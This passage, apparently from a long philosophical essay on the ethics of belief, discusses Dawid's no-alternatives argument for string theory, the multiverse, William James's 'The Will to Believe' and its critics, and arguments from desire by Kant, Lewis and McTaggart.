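Call the theory's adequacy T and the failure to find a rival F. The proof shows that

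P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum, over all pairs i < k, of yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ)

Here yᵢ is the probability that exactly i rivals exist. If i rivals exist, tᵢ is the probability that the theory is adequate, and fᵢ is the probability that scientists fail to find a rival, averaged over how hard the problem might be. The third and fourth assumptions ensure that neither bracket is ever negative, and the fifth ensures that at least one term in the sum is positive. The left side is therefore positive, so F makes T more probable.

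The theorem does not determine how much the failure to find rivals raises a theory's probability. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many, and has an 80 per cent chance of being adequate if it has none and a 20 per cent chance if it has many. Its prior probability is then 50 per cent. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be manageable or too hard for present-day physicists. If many rivals exist, physicists miss them all 40 per cent of the time when the problem is manageable and 95 per cent of the time when it is too hard. If they report finding none, the theory's probability rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. But the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 50 to about 58 per cent, so the failure supports that claim slightly more than it supports the theory.

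Dawid and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and Dawid uses his other two arguments to reduce it. If theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, the lack of rivals was probably not just due to physicists' limitations. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it strongly before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012, partly because nobody had come up with a workable alternative. String theory is much harder to understand than its predecessors, so their success may not carry over to it. Dawid thinks that string theory's unexpected explanations help here, because they suggest that physicists understand the subject well enough to judge.

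### Objections to Dawid

In the *Nature* article *Defend the integrity of physics*, the cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014) accused Dawid of "moving the goalposts". They said that we cannot know there are no alternatives, and that physics may not need a single theory of all the forces. They also listed attractive theories that turned out to be wrong, including Lord Kelvin's idea that atoms are vortices and Fred Hoyle's idea that the universe has always looked much the same. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what observation would persuade them to give it up, and said that if none would, the theory is not science. Flew had asked believers nearly the same question.

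Part of this dispute is about the word "valid". Ellis and Silk took Dawid to be saying that string theory "should be taken to be valid", but he claims only that it has become more probable. Their list of failures is a better objection, because anyone who argues from a field's past successes must also count its failures and decide which past theories were similar enough to include. Even the successes are open to question. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls general relativity an awkward precedent, because Einstein checked it against the orbit of Mercury while he was developing it, and it had rivals at the time.

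Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, argued in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, assumed that light waves needed a medium, and on that assumption there was no alternative to the ether. Rovelli also denies that string theory is without rivals. Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, argues that the chance that a theory has undiscovered rivals depends partly on how scientific communities are organised. If nearly all the jobs in a field go to people working on one theory, their failure to find another is weak evidence that there isn't one.

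The philosopher van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, says that the theorem begs the question. Its fourth and fifth assumptions make a theory's probability depend on how many unknown rivals it has, and a strict empiricist would ask why it should. The dependence would hold if scientists picked theories at random, but they don't. It would also hold if we could trust scientists to pick well, but that trust is itself non-empirical evidence.

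Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 10 per cent, and the first five imply some background claim. Ruling out the first hypothesis makes the background claim less probable. He uses this drop to lower the other four hypotheses that imply the claim to just under 10 per cent, so that having fewer rivals makes them less probable. This counts the same evidence twice, because Bayes' rule already includes the drop when it raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses to about 11 per cent.

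His question about the fourth and fifth assumptions is harder to dismiss, but Dawid has a reasonable answer. We can trust even a well-tested theory to predict the next experiment only if a limited number of other theories fit the same data and predict something different. An empiricist who trusts tested theories already assumes this, though he can still doubt that it holds for string theory. Tushar Menon has argued that the no-alternatives argument carries real weight only if people choose implausible priors for the number of rivals. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful field. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) described opinion on string theory as still highly divergent.

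### The multiverse

Ellis and Silk also attacked the multiverse, the idea that regions far beyond our view have different constants of nature, or even different local laws. They objected that it could explain anything, since every combination of constants would exist somewhere. According to Scientific American, their article led to a workshop in Munich, where physicists and philosophers of science met to discuss the accusation.

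Carroll, an American physicist, replied that testability comes in degrees. At one extreme are Freud's and Adler's theories, which Popper thought no imaginable observation would contradict. We can imagine looking beyond the cosmic horizon, though nobody can do it. The laws of physics allow an accelerator the size of the galaxy, but nobody will build one. Other tests are practical but can check only some versions of a theory, and a few, such as checking whether massive bodies bend light, could refute a theory outright. Carroll thinks the important difference is between Freud's and Adler's theories and all the others, because the others make definite claims that could be true.

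Some versions of the multiverse are partly testable. In one, new universes form like bubbles in a rapidly expanding space. If they form often enough, some should have bumped into ours and left circular marks in the radiation from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to set limits on how often bubbles can form. Carroll thinks it would be strange to call the theory scientific if bubbles are common and unscientific if they are rare.

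That a claim could be true is little reason to take it seriously, since Russell's teapot could be real too. Carroll also requires that the claim affect how we understand what we observe. The multiverse meets this condition because it affects how we understand the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which makes the universe's expansion speed up if it is positive. Simple estimates from quantum theory are about 10^120 times larger than the observed value. Physicists have looked for a mechanism that would make the constant small, but if it varies from region to region of the multiverse, there may be no such mechanism.

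In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg (not the Alvin Weinberg who wrote about reactors) used the multiverse to make a prediction about the cosmological constant. If the constant is large and positive, space expands too fast for galaxies to form, and if it is large and negative, the universe soon collapses. Observers can therefore exist only where the constant is small, but galaxies can form without it being zero, so there is no reason to expect exactly zero. According to Carroll, Weinberg concluded that the constant should be nonzero and close to the limits astronomers had set by then. Many physicists expected some unknown principle to make it exactly zero. In 1998 two teams studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which a small positive constant explains most easily.

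To illustrate the effect on credences with invented numbers, suppose that a physicist in 1997 gives 70 per cent to a mechanism that makes the constant zero, 20 per cent to a mechanism that makes it small but not zero, and 10 per cent to the multiverse. Suppose also that the chance of a value like the one found in 1998 is zero on the first view, 20 per cent on the second and 50 per cent on the third. After the finding, the physicist's credence in the multiverse rises from 10 to about 56 per cent, and credence in the second mechanism rises from 20 to about 44 per cent. Most of the multiverse's gain comes from ruling out the first mechanism. The evidence favours the multiverse over the second mechanism by a factor of only 2.5.

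Ellis and Silk went too far in saying that the multiverse explanation would work whatever astronomers observed, because a constant of exactly zero would have counted against it. They make a better point when they say that other theories can also explain why the constant is not huge. The 50 per cent in the example is also hard to justify, because cosmologists do not agree on how to calculate what a typical observer in an infinite multiverse should see. The observed value is far closer to Weinberg's limit than to the quantum estimate, but it is still perhaps a hundred times or more below that limit. Carroll himself thinks that reasonable credence in the multiverse could still be anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent a century from now.

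### How support reaches an untestable claim

*Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) calls the multiverse a prediction of theories that are falsifiable in principle, not a theory in its own right. In that respect it resembles the spaceship, though it is several steps removed from well-tested laws rather than one. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that the early universe went through inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion. If it did, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that inflation continues forever in some regions, and if it does, a 50 per cent chance that the constants differ between regions. Multiplying these gives a 28 per cent chance of a multiverse by this route. If new observations raise her confidence in inflation to 95 per cent, the figure rises only to about 33 per cent, because the two less certain steps limit it more and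 observations of inflation do little to strengthen them.

So an untestable claim has support if it follows, at least probably, from something people have tested, and it has more support when fewer of the steps linking the two are doubtful. Nothing we have tested supports the claim that the teapot exists. The flowers gave some support to the claim that there was a gardener, but the believer lost most of it when he gave up each feature that a test could have detected. Someone who infers a claim from the lack of alternatives also needs a record of how often such inferences have turned out right. Dawid and colleagues say that their argument could in principle support philosophical theories, which often owe their reputation to the lack of any other consistent answer. But they add that these theories have no record of empirical testing, so nobody can tell how much weight the argument should have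 there.

By this standard, belief in God could also have support. Some theists argue that a creator best explains why the constants of nature permit life, an observation that some physicists explain with a multiverse. If such constants are more probable with a creator than without one, belief in God has more support than belief in the teapot. How much more depends on what a creator would be likely to want, and theists have no tested theory of that.

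## May desire decide a question that evidence cannot?

Someone may weigh all the indirect evidence for a creator and still not know whether there is one. Clifford would have told her to suspend judgment. In *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture to philosophy clubs at Yale and Brown, the American psychologist and philosopher William James defended her right to believe what she hopes is true, but only under certain conditions.

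### James's argument

James uses "hypothesis" for anything a person might believe and "option" for a choice between two hypotheses. His exception covers only genuine options, which are living, forced and momentous. An option is living if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. James told his audience that a choice between Islam and theosophy, a mystical movement of the time, was probably dead for them, but that a choice between Christianity and agnosticism was not. An option is forced if there is no third course. Someone deciding whether to go out with or without an umbrella can avoid the choice by staying at home, but everyone must either accept a truth or go without it. An option is momentous if the chance is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is irreversible. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. A chemist who spends a year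 testing a hypothesis faces no such option, because if the tests are inconclusive he has lost only time.

James argues that when a genuine option "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds", our passional nature may decide it, and indeed must. He counts fear, hope, prejudice, imitation and the pressure of our social circle as part of our passional nature, along with desire. He says "must" because he thinks a person who leaves the question open is also following a passion, the fear of being wrong. She runs the same risk of missing the truth as someone who answers no.

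James supports this by separating two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors. A person who believed nothing would make no errors but would also miss every truth. He compared Clifford to a general who keeps his soldiers out of battle forever so that none is wounded. In James's view, we cannot determine from evidence which aim matters more, since our ranking of them expresses what we fear and hope for.

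James then reduces religion to two claims. The first is that the best things are the eternal ones, which ultimately prevail in the universe. The second is that we are better off even now if we believe the first. If both are true, a person who waits for proof loses the benefit just as surely as a person who denies them. James compares the person who waits to a man who keeps putting off a proposal because he isn't perfectly sure the woman will be an angel once they are married, and so loses her as completely as if he had married someone else.

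James agreed with Clifford on most other matters. He saw no reason for his listeners to hurry to form a view on X-rays, which physicists had only just discovered, and he thought people judging a scientific theory should wait for the evidence.

James argues that a person need not wait for evidence in religion in a note from his earlier essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*, which the philosopher Peter Suber includes in his collection *Quotations on the Ethics of Belief*. James compares the rule against believing anything unverified to the rules that insurers follow. An insurer loses money on some policies but comes out ahead over thousands of them. Similarly, people who believe only what they have verified will miss some truths but do better in the long run. But James says that the individual has no long run in religion. It is "now or never with him", so he may choose which risk to take.

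Charles Sanders Peirce had already described a case that counts against this. In 1878 he imagined a man who must draw one card, knowing that a red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He can draw from a pack with 25 red cards and one black, or from one with 25 black cards and one red. He will never draw again, but he would be a fool not to choose the first pack. So the odds should guide even a choice made only once. James's note still has some force against a rule of never playing at all, since a rule that works well on average may be a poor one for somebody with a single chance. But people form thousands of beliefs in a lifetime, and a habit of believing what they hope for will affect many of them.

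### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James has a separate argument for cases in which believing something makes it more likely to be true. In *The Sentiment of Rationality* he imagines climbing in the Alps and reaching a dangerous spot that he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap and has no evidence that he can. Confidence will steady his feet, but doubt will make him hesitate until he is exhausted and falls. James concludes that he should believe he will succeed.

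*The Will to Believe* adds social examples. If I refuse to assume that you like me until you prove it, you will probably never come to like me. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers rely on each other, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers trusted each other to rise together, nobody would try to rob trains.

Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, two American philosophers who side with Clifford, think the climber is no exception to Clifford's principle. A reflective climber knows that confidence improves his chances and that he is confident, so he has evidence that he will survive. Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, replies that the climber has this evidence only after he has become confident. Suppose his chance of surviving equals his credence that he will, so that he is sure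 to live if he is certain and has a 40 per cent chance if he is 40 per cent confident. Any credence will then be accurate once he adopts it, so he cannot use the evidence to choose one.

Magnus then adds a 10 per cent risk that something such as a gust of wind will spoil the jump, which makes the climber's chance of success nine-tenths of his credence. If he is certain of success, he has a 90 per cent chance. If he then insists on being exactly as confident as his chances warrant, he must lower his credence to 90 per cent, which reduces his chance to 81 per cent. Lowering his credence to 81 reduces his chance to about 73, and so on. The two match only at zero, where he dies. This looks like an exception to Blanshard's rule that assent should equal the evidence, though Blanshard could think of none.

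A real climber may not need to believe he will make the jump, since he can fix his eyes on the far ledge and jump as hard as he can while thinking that his odds are poor. If he can make it only by believing he will, James seems right that he should believe it if he can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so.

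Aikin and Talisse find James's advice about friendship and love slimy, because a stalker may also insist that his victim must love him. Magnus answers that James needs only some cases in which belief may go beyond the evidence. One partner in a romance may believe that the two are in love before the other is ready to say so, and the relationship might not survive without that belief.

None of this applies directly to God. James wrote that our wishes should have no part in questions about the stars or past history, because our beliefs don't change those facts. God's existence seems to be a fact of that kind. But James suggests that the gods may be like people who open up only to those who meet them halfway. If so, belief would not make God exist, but it might give the believer evidence that the sceptic never gets.

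Ornstein (1964), in a thesis on James's essay, objects that people who must believe a hypothesis before they can test it are not really testing it. His objection is good if sincere believers in any religion would have much the same experiences whether or not their gods exist, because those experiences would then be little evidence either way. It is also unclear why meeting the gods halfway requires belief. A person who is unsure about God can pray, just as a person can invite a stranger to lunch to find out whether she might make a good friend.

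### One standard or two?

Scholars disagree about whether James wanted a separate standard for religion. Klein (2015) discusses two recent readings in *Science, Religion, and "The Will to Believe"*. The historian David Hollinger thinks James gave religion its own sphere, where the rules of science do not apply. The philosopher Cheryl Misak thinks James kept a single standard but loosened it by counting the satisfaction of holding a belief as evidence for it.

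Klein agrees with Misak that James wanted one standard but denies that James loosened it. Klein reads James as arguing that scientists have to adopt hypotheses before they have evidence for them, because nobody would do the research without some faith in the result. Anyone who accepts this in science cannot consistently forbid it in religion. On this reading, James claims only that people who already accept scientific standards can also have religious faith without contradicting themselves, and he leaves open whether those standards are correct.

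The history supports Klein. James worried about educated people who despaired because they could not reconcile science with religion. He had addressed them in *Is Life Worth Living?*, which estimated that about 3,000 people a year killed themselves in the United States. When he came to Brown to discuss the essay, a student named John Boodin mocked his theory, and James replied with a long and passionate speech. He later said that *The Will to Believe* grew out of that exchange. In an 1896 letter he said he had written it for "a limited set of studious persons" and not for mankind at large.

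But the comparison with science supports less than James wanted. A chemist must take a hypothesis seriously enough to test it, but he doesn't have to believe it, and he expects the tests to end. James's chemist gives up after an inconclusive year, whereas religious believers don't usually set a date to stop. A closer parallel to the chemist would be someone who lives as a Christian for a few years to see what happens.

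Klein also points out a gap in James's reasoning. People who cannot wait for evidence have no duty to wait for it, but it doesn't follow that they may let their wishes decide, since they could toss a coin instead. He notes that someone might even prefer the coin, because wishes are liable to bias the answer.

Magnus thinks that Aikin and Talisse overlook half of James's case. They assume it covers only beliefs that help make themselves true, but James also argues from the risk of error, which exists wherever evidence falls short of proof. People have to decide when the evidence is good enough, and their decision depends partly on which mistakes they would most regret.

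Magnus borrows the example of the physician Barry Marshall from Klein. In the early 1980s doctors thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Marshall and his collaborators found that patients with ulcers tended to have a certain bacterium, but it might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Nearly all cats carried related bacteria without getting ulcers, and infecting piglets had no effect. So Marshall drank a vial of the bacteria and fell ill, which showed they could cause disease. Later research confirmed the link with ulcers, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

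One could say that Marshall merely gambled on his theory without believing it, since his research funding was running out. Magnus replies that Marshall wanted to treat patients with antibiotics even before he experimented on himself. Marshall and his colleagues had the same things at stake in treating a patient, so their disagreement about whether to do so suggests that he was more confident than they were.

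That seems right, but it doesn't show that Marshall's confidence exceeded his evidence. He knew his own results well and may have judged them better than his colleagues did. Magnus also says that rules about belief should not condemn prize-winning science. But Clifford's shipowner is guilty even if his ship arrives safely, so Marshall's belief isn't justified just because it turned out to be true. Other scientists have been just as sure of theories that failed.

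### Is the religious option forced?

James thinks that answering "I don't know" when asked whether God exists amounts in practice to disbelief, because he measures belief by action. Klein traces this idea to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who described belief as a readiness to act. In James's example, a man who doubts that his house needs insurance leaves it uninsured, just as he would if he were sure it didn't. Klein admits that agnostics and atheists do not behave exactly alike, since an agnostic may go on studying religions. But many of James's Protestant listeners assumed that God saves people through their faith, and in that case studying religions without faith will not save the agnostic.

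Bertrand Russell replied in a 1909 essay that people often act on a claim without believing it. A walker who reaches a fork with no signpost must take one of the roads to have any chance of arriving, but he doesn't have to believe it is the right one. He will ask the first person he meets. Most people who insure their houses against fire expect the houses never to burn down. A doubter who has to act one way or the other can likewise go to church, pray and give to the poor without believing.

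James could answer that religion is different because the benefit comes from belief itself. That is his second religious claim, and if it is true, the option is forced. But a person needs some reason to accept the claim before she can treat the option as forced. Psychologists can study whether believers are happier, but nobody can now check whether God rewards belief over honest doubt, and God might do the reverse. James himself said that if he were God, he would enjoy refusing heaven to people who had believed out of mere calculation.

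James could also insist that belief is only a readiness to act. In a footnote he says that the whole defence of religious faith depends on action, and that faith would be superfluous if believers and unbelievers behaved alike. But Clifford already allowed people to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief. If belief is only a readiness to act, James and Clifford disagree much less than they seem to.

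### Who decides that the intellect cannot?

James's exception applies only where the intellect cannot settle the question, and he gives no test for that. How often it applies depends on what "settle" means. He often writes as if Clifford demanded evidence strong enough to compel assent, though Klein considers this unfair. By that standard, the intellect settles almost nothing outside arithmetic, so the exception would be very wide. It might even cover the shipowner, since nothing he knew proved that the ship would sink. If James instead means that the evidence on each side is exactly equal, his exception will hardly ever apply.

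Usually the evidence supports some degree of confidence between full belief and full disbelief. It may, for example, warrant being 20 per cent confident that there is life after death. The evidence then settles how confident to be, though not whether there is such a life, so desire has nothing left to decide about how confident to be. A person who stops at 20 per cent may simply be reporting how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and need not be afraid of error.

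Russell made a similar complaint in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945). He imagined meeting a stranger on a train and wondering whether his name was Ebenezer Wilkes Smith. If Russell admits that he doesn't know, he has no chance of believing the truth about the name, but if he decides to believe it, he may be right. Someone who had hoped for years to meet an Ebenezer Wilkes Smith would then have reason to believe it of every stranger. This is absurd because we know very few people have that name, and Russell complained that James never mentions probability. The example is unfair in one respect, since the stranger's name is not a momentous question and evidence could settle it. Still, it shows why wanting to believe truths cannot by itself justify a guess.

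People who want to believe something also have a motive to call the question undecidable. James relies on the fact that philosophers have disagreed about nearly everything, but disagreement shows only that nobody has a proof everyone accepts. He also says that Clifford thought the evidence against Christianity was amply sufficient. If so, the two men disagreed about what the evidence showed, and they would have to argue about that before either could call the question undecidable.

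### Does a living option only reflect upbringing?

James admits that whether a hypothesis is alive or dead for a person depends mostly on its prestige. He told his listeners that they believed in molecules, democracy and Protestant Christianity "all for no reasons worthy of the name". As Protestants, they could not take holy water seriously as a means of salvation. Belief in the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, was dead for them but alive for an Arab who had not yet made up his mind. So two equally thoughtful people with the same evidence, one raised in Boston and the other in Cairo, may have a right to different beliefs, although their upbringing doesn't make either belief more likely to be true.

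Klein interprets a living hypothesis as one that the person is able to accept voluntarily. This doesn't imply that living hypotheses have more evidence behind them. But it also means that requiring a hypothesis to be alive does nothing to keep out bad beliefs, since a cult's doctrines are alive for people who grew up in it. James answered critics who brought up superstition by saying that living options never seem absurd to the people who have them, which is surely true but is exactly what worried the critics.

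A defender of James can say that he was asking only for tolerance, since he ended the lecture by urging people to respect each other's mental freedom. That respect is a good reason not to persecute the believer in Boston or the one in Cairo, but each should still ask whether he would be as confident if he had grown up in the other's city.

### Does James allow any comforting belief?

In *"The Will to Believe" and the Duty to Doubt* (1899), Dickinson Miller, a former student of James's, called desire "a quaint fortune-teller" and said that James was really defending a will to make-believe. Koopman (2017), in *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James*, also quotes the British philosopher L. T. Hobhouse, who took James to mean that we make things true by believing them, and that we may believe them without seriously asking whether they are true.

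Hobhouse's version is unfair, because James restricted self-fulfilling belief to facts that depend on us. In a letter of 1904, probably to Hobhouse, James protested that he had surrounded his permission with "restrictions and signboards of danger". He wished he had called the essay *The Right to Believe*. He said that his critic feared superstition, whereas he himself feared a dried-up life in which narrow-minded scientists had the last word.

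The philosopher Henry Jackman adds that the restrictions would make no sense if James had only been recommending useful beliefs. A belief can be useful even when the evidence is against it, but James never allows wishes to overrule evidence. James says that nobody in bed with rheumatism can believe he is well just by wishing it, or believe that the two dollars in his pocket are a hundred.

James's restrictions still permit many beliefs. Suppose a widow wants to believe that her husband is alive in heaven. The hypothesis is live for her, the question is momentous, she would lose the comfort by waiting, and she has no evidence that settles the matter. James would allow her to believe it, and many people who are not religious would be reluctant to argue with her.

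Torquemada's belief that fire might save heretics from hell seems to pass the same tests. James blamed the Inquisition on the doctrine that people can be absolutely certain, and asked everyone to treat their beliefs as open to correction. But his conditions for a genuine option don't limit how confident people may become or what they may do to others. He speaks of believing "at our own risk", which describes the widow well enough, but other people bore the risk of Torquemada's belief. In a later lecture, included in *On Pragmatism and the Will to Believe*, James says that a belief must not clash with other vital benefits, above all those of our other beliefs. A fanatic whose beliefs all fit together could meet that condition too.

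Magnus proposes a narrower limit. When a belief cannot affect the outcome, a person may consider what she would gain or lose by holding it, both if it is true and if it is false, but not how good it would be for the claim to be true. So Marshall could not believe that bacteria cause ulcers just because that would be convenient. But the widow's comfort comes from believing in heaven, and she has it whether or not heaven exists. Unless Magnus excludes such gains, his limit allows comforting beliefs.

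Aikin and Talisse share Clifford's worry about habit and compare a person who makes one exception to a dieter who says "just this once". Magnus says he sometimes means to eat two sweets and eats the whole packet, but that this is no reason to abolish sweets.

Koopman defends James by reading him as a psychologist of habit. On this reading, when we cannot control the facts, we can still change ourselves instead of sinking into inaction. James had done something like this at 28, when he wrote in his diary that he would assume "until next year" that free will was no illusion, and that his first act of free will would be to believe in it. Koopman's reading makes good sense of the diary and the climber, but it helps less with God, because changing our habits does not change whether God exists.

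### Treating belief like action

Some recent philosophers go further than James and want to replace the rule of evidence rather than make an exception to it. In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), the American philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that we should judge whether a belief is rational the same way we judge anything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected results, then so is holding a belief. She also rejects the common compromise that a belief can be irrational in one sense, because it lacks evidence, and rational in another, because it is useful.

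Miriam McCormick reaches a related conclusion in *Believing Against the Evidence* (2015). She argues that beliefs and actions both express our agency, so the same ultimate standards apply to both, and that people may hold some beliefs for reasons other than evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example that suits this view. A father comes home to a suspicious smell, and his teenage son says it is incense. The father has moderate evidence that the boy is using drugs, but he knows that believing this will badly damage their relationship. He may have a practical reason to leave the question open, or even to believe his son.

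Evidentialists reply that such benefits are reasons to cause a belief and not reasons to hold it. Suppose a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who believes that the number of stars is even. That would be a good reason to take a pill that produced the belief. But the money is irrelevant to someone who asks herself whether the number is even. The philosopher Nishi Shah argues that such benefits are irrelevant whenever we consider whether to believe something, because the question immediately becomes whether it is true.

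In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard grants for the sake of argument that nobody can believe anything without evidence. She answers that evidence may cause a belief without being the person's reason for holding it. For example, a nervous swimmer might look over her best times before a race. The times make her confident, but she looked at them because confidence would help her swim.

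An evidentialist can say that the swimmer has merely found a way to cause a belief in herself. The two sides agree about most of the facts, including that the pill might be worth taking and that the million dollars is not evidence about the stars. They disagree about whether the resulting belief is rational, which depends partly on what they mean by "rational".

Rinard's principle also sets a single standard for testable and untestable claims. Under it, a large enough reward could make it rational to believe that the Earth is flat. In practice, false beliefs about ships and bridges usually have bad consequences, so people who want good results have to follow the evidence closely. A false belief about the Absolute may have no bad consequences, which leaves people more room to believe what comforts them. The shipowner can also be at fault under this principle, provided the emigrants' lives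 count among the results.

But when someone holds a belief for its benefits, her belief gives others little evidence that it is true. If the widow tells a neighbour that there is a heaven, he may take her word as slight evidence for it. Once he learns that she believes it because it comforts her, and would believe it just as firmly if there were no heaven, he has no more reason to believe in heaven than he had before she spoke.

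## Do the needs of our whole nature tell us anything about the world?

James says that the widow may believe her husband is in heaven, since nothing settles the matter. She could go further and argue that her longing to see him again bears on it, because people would not long so deeply for another life if there were none. On this view, her needs are evidence, or a kind of insight that the intellect lacks. If she is right, Clifford would have to weigh her longing along with the other evidence, and she would need no exception to his rule.

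F. H. Bradley held a cautious version of this view. In *Appearance and Reality* (1893) he wrote that a conclusion that fails to satisfy our whole nature falls short of perfection. If he found a truth hateful, he would not deny it, but he would insist that the inquiry was still open. However, someone who reopens only the inquiries that reach unwelcome conclusions will come to believe too many pleasant things. Similarly, an accountant who rechecks the books only when they show a loss will miss the errors that make a loss look like a profit.

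### From needs to facts

Immanuel Kant gave the most elaborate argument from needs in his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He had already argued that theoretical reasoning can neither prove nor disprove God's existence, so he started from morality. He held that we have a duty to pursue the highest good, a world in which people are perfectly virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. He reasoned that we cannot have a duty to pursue something impossible, so the highest good must be possible. But nobody becomes perfectly virtuous in one lifetime, so we must have endless time to approach perfect virtue. People's happiness doesn't naturally match their virtue either, so there must be a moral author of nature who can make it match.

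Kant called God, immortality and freedom "postulates" of practical reason, meaning claims that we cannot prove by theoretical reasoning but must assume if our duties are to make sense. He denied that the postulates extend our theoretical knowledge, so his position is somewhere between treating our moral needs as evidence for these claims and merely permitting us to believe them.

Thomas Wizenmann, a young German philosopher, objected that a man in love with a beauty who exists only in his imagination could use the same argument to conclude that she must exist. Kant replied that the lover's need comes from inclination, whereas the need for God comes from a duty that binds every rational being. This answers the objection about the lover, but a duty to pursue something is still a weak reason to think it possible. A lifeboat crew ought to try to save everyone on a wreck, but they don't infer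 from this that everyone can be saved. If perfect justice is impossible, the natural conclusion is that we should get as close to it as we can.

Balfour, who said that science also rests on beliefs nobody can prove, appealed to needs more directly. He thought that we believe in a material world because we need to, and that our moral needs deserve similar respect. But someone who stops believing in physical objects such as stairs will soon get hurt, whatever he can prove, while someone who stops believing in Providence suffers no comparable harm, or at least none that other people could agree on.

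C. S. Lewis made the best-known argument from desire in *Mere Christianity* (1952). He observed that babies feel hunger and food exists, and that ducklings want to swim and water exists. He concluded that if he had a desire that nothing in this world could satisfy, the most probable explanation was that he had been made for another world. In an earlier sermon, *The Weight of Glory*, he acknowledged that a man starving on a raft may never get any bread, but argued that his hunger still shows that he belongs to a species that eats and lives in a world where food exists.

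People often quote William James in support of the view that our needs are evidence about the world, because he wrote in *The Sentiment of Rationality* that "the whole man within us is at work when we form our philosophical opinions". This is surely right as psychology. But a juror's dislike of the defendant's accent can also influence a verdict, and that doesn't make the verdict more reliable. James's remark supports the view only if taste and passion tend to lead people toward the truth.

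### McTaggart's replies

McTaggart (1906), a Cambridge philosopher, examined arguments of this kind one at a time in *Some Dogmas of Religion*. He saw no reason to believe in God but thought metaphysics could justify belief in immortality, so he had no general preference for gloomy conclusions.

He began with the argument that a doctrine must be true because the universe would be intolerably bad if it were false. He noted that people disagree about what is intolerable, and that a Viking might have found an eternity without fighting unbearable. But even when everyone agrees that the universe would be very bad without God or immortality, the argument assumes that the universe is not very bad. We could know that only by first answering the questions the argument is meant to settle, such as whether there is a God and whether we are immortal.

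McTaggart also thought we could not infer that we are immortal by first proving, on other grounds, that a good God rules the universe. He argued that even the slightest toothache proves that the universe contains some evil, so whatever governs it allows some evil, and we cannot tell how much it will allow. Some metaphysicians reply that evil is not real, but then the loss of heaven would not be a real evil either, and the argument could not use it as a reason to expect immortality.

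McTaggart's toothache example supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. A kind man sometimes breaks a promise, but his friends still think he is very unlikely to commit murder. In the same way, a good God might permit toothache and still be unlikely to permit something far worse. McTaggart answers that we trust a friend because we have seen how he behaves. We have seen only a few thousand years of what God does, on one planet, and much of it does not look kind. According to an old legend, Judas once gave a cloak to a leper, but it would be a bad mistake to infer from that one act that he led a virtuous life.

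McTaggart then considered the claim that our deepest aspirations must be fulfilled because they are as real as anything else in the world. He agreed that they are real, but replied that real desires often go unfulfilled. Many people wanted the Stuart claimant to win the British throne in 1745, but he lost. Noble desires can fail too. I may want to save a drowning man, but he may sink before I reach him. Different people's deep desires also conflict. Some long to live forever, while others long to lose their separate identity. Some want an omnipotent God to exist, while others feel that, given so much suffering, such a God would be the worst evil of all. McTaggart suspected that people who say what "the human heart" demands have considered only people like themselves.

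Lewis can answer the point about 1745 with his example of the starving man, because he claims only that a natural desire has some object, not that everyone obtains it. The conflicting desires are harder for him to explain. He could say that the longing for heaven is natural and the longing for extinction is not. But many people would also like to stay young forever or to know the future, and Lewis would need a way to tell which desires are natural without first checking which have objects.

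Others argue that a doctrine must be false if believing it would paralyse us. McTaggart replied that the harm would come from the belief, and that a true belief can do harm. At most, the argument would show that people will not believe the doctrine. He also doubted that anyone would be paralysed. Even if materialism is true and the human race eventually freezes, it is better to be fed than hungry in the meantime. Preachers have always complained that people think too little about the distant future, and many people have sinned while firmly believing they would go to hell if they died in the act. People are therefore unlikely to stop working because of what will happen in a few million years.

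A more philosophical version says that practice is supreme over theory, because all thinking is an activity with a purpose. McTaggart pointed out that a man may study medicine only because he wants to cure his patients, but it would be absurd for him to conclude that he will cure all of them. Likewise, someone may investigate the universe hoping to find that it is good, but this hope does not entitle them to assume that it is.

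McTaggart also applied the argument from bad consequences to itself. If nothing very bad can be true, we can never judge anything real to be very bad. If we woke up in the hell described by Tertullian, an early Christian writer who looked forward to watching the damned burn, we would have to conclude that it was not very bad, because it was real. McTaggart thought this would destroy morality, which must be free to condemn whatever exists, so the argument should be rejected by its own standard. Russell (1906), in his *Review of Some Dogmas of Religion*, called the chapter a masterpiece and particularly praised this point.

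The point works against people who say that very bad things *cannot* be true, but not against someone who says only that they are improbable. If she woke up in hell, she could admit that something improbable had happened and still call it hell. But she would need evidence that very bad things are improbable, and their badness is not evidence of that.

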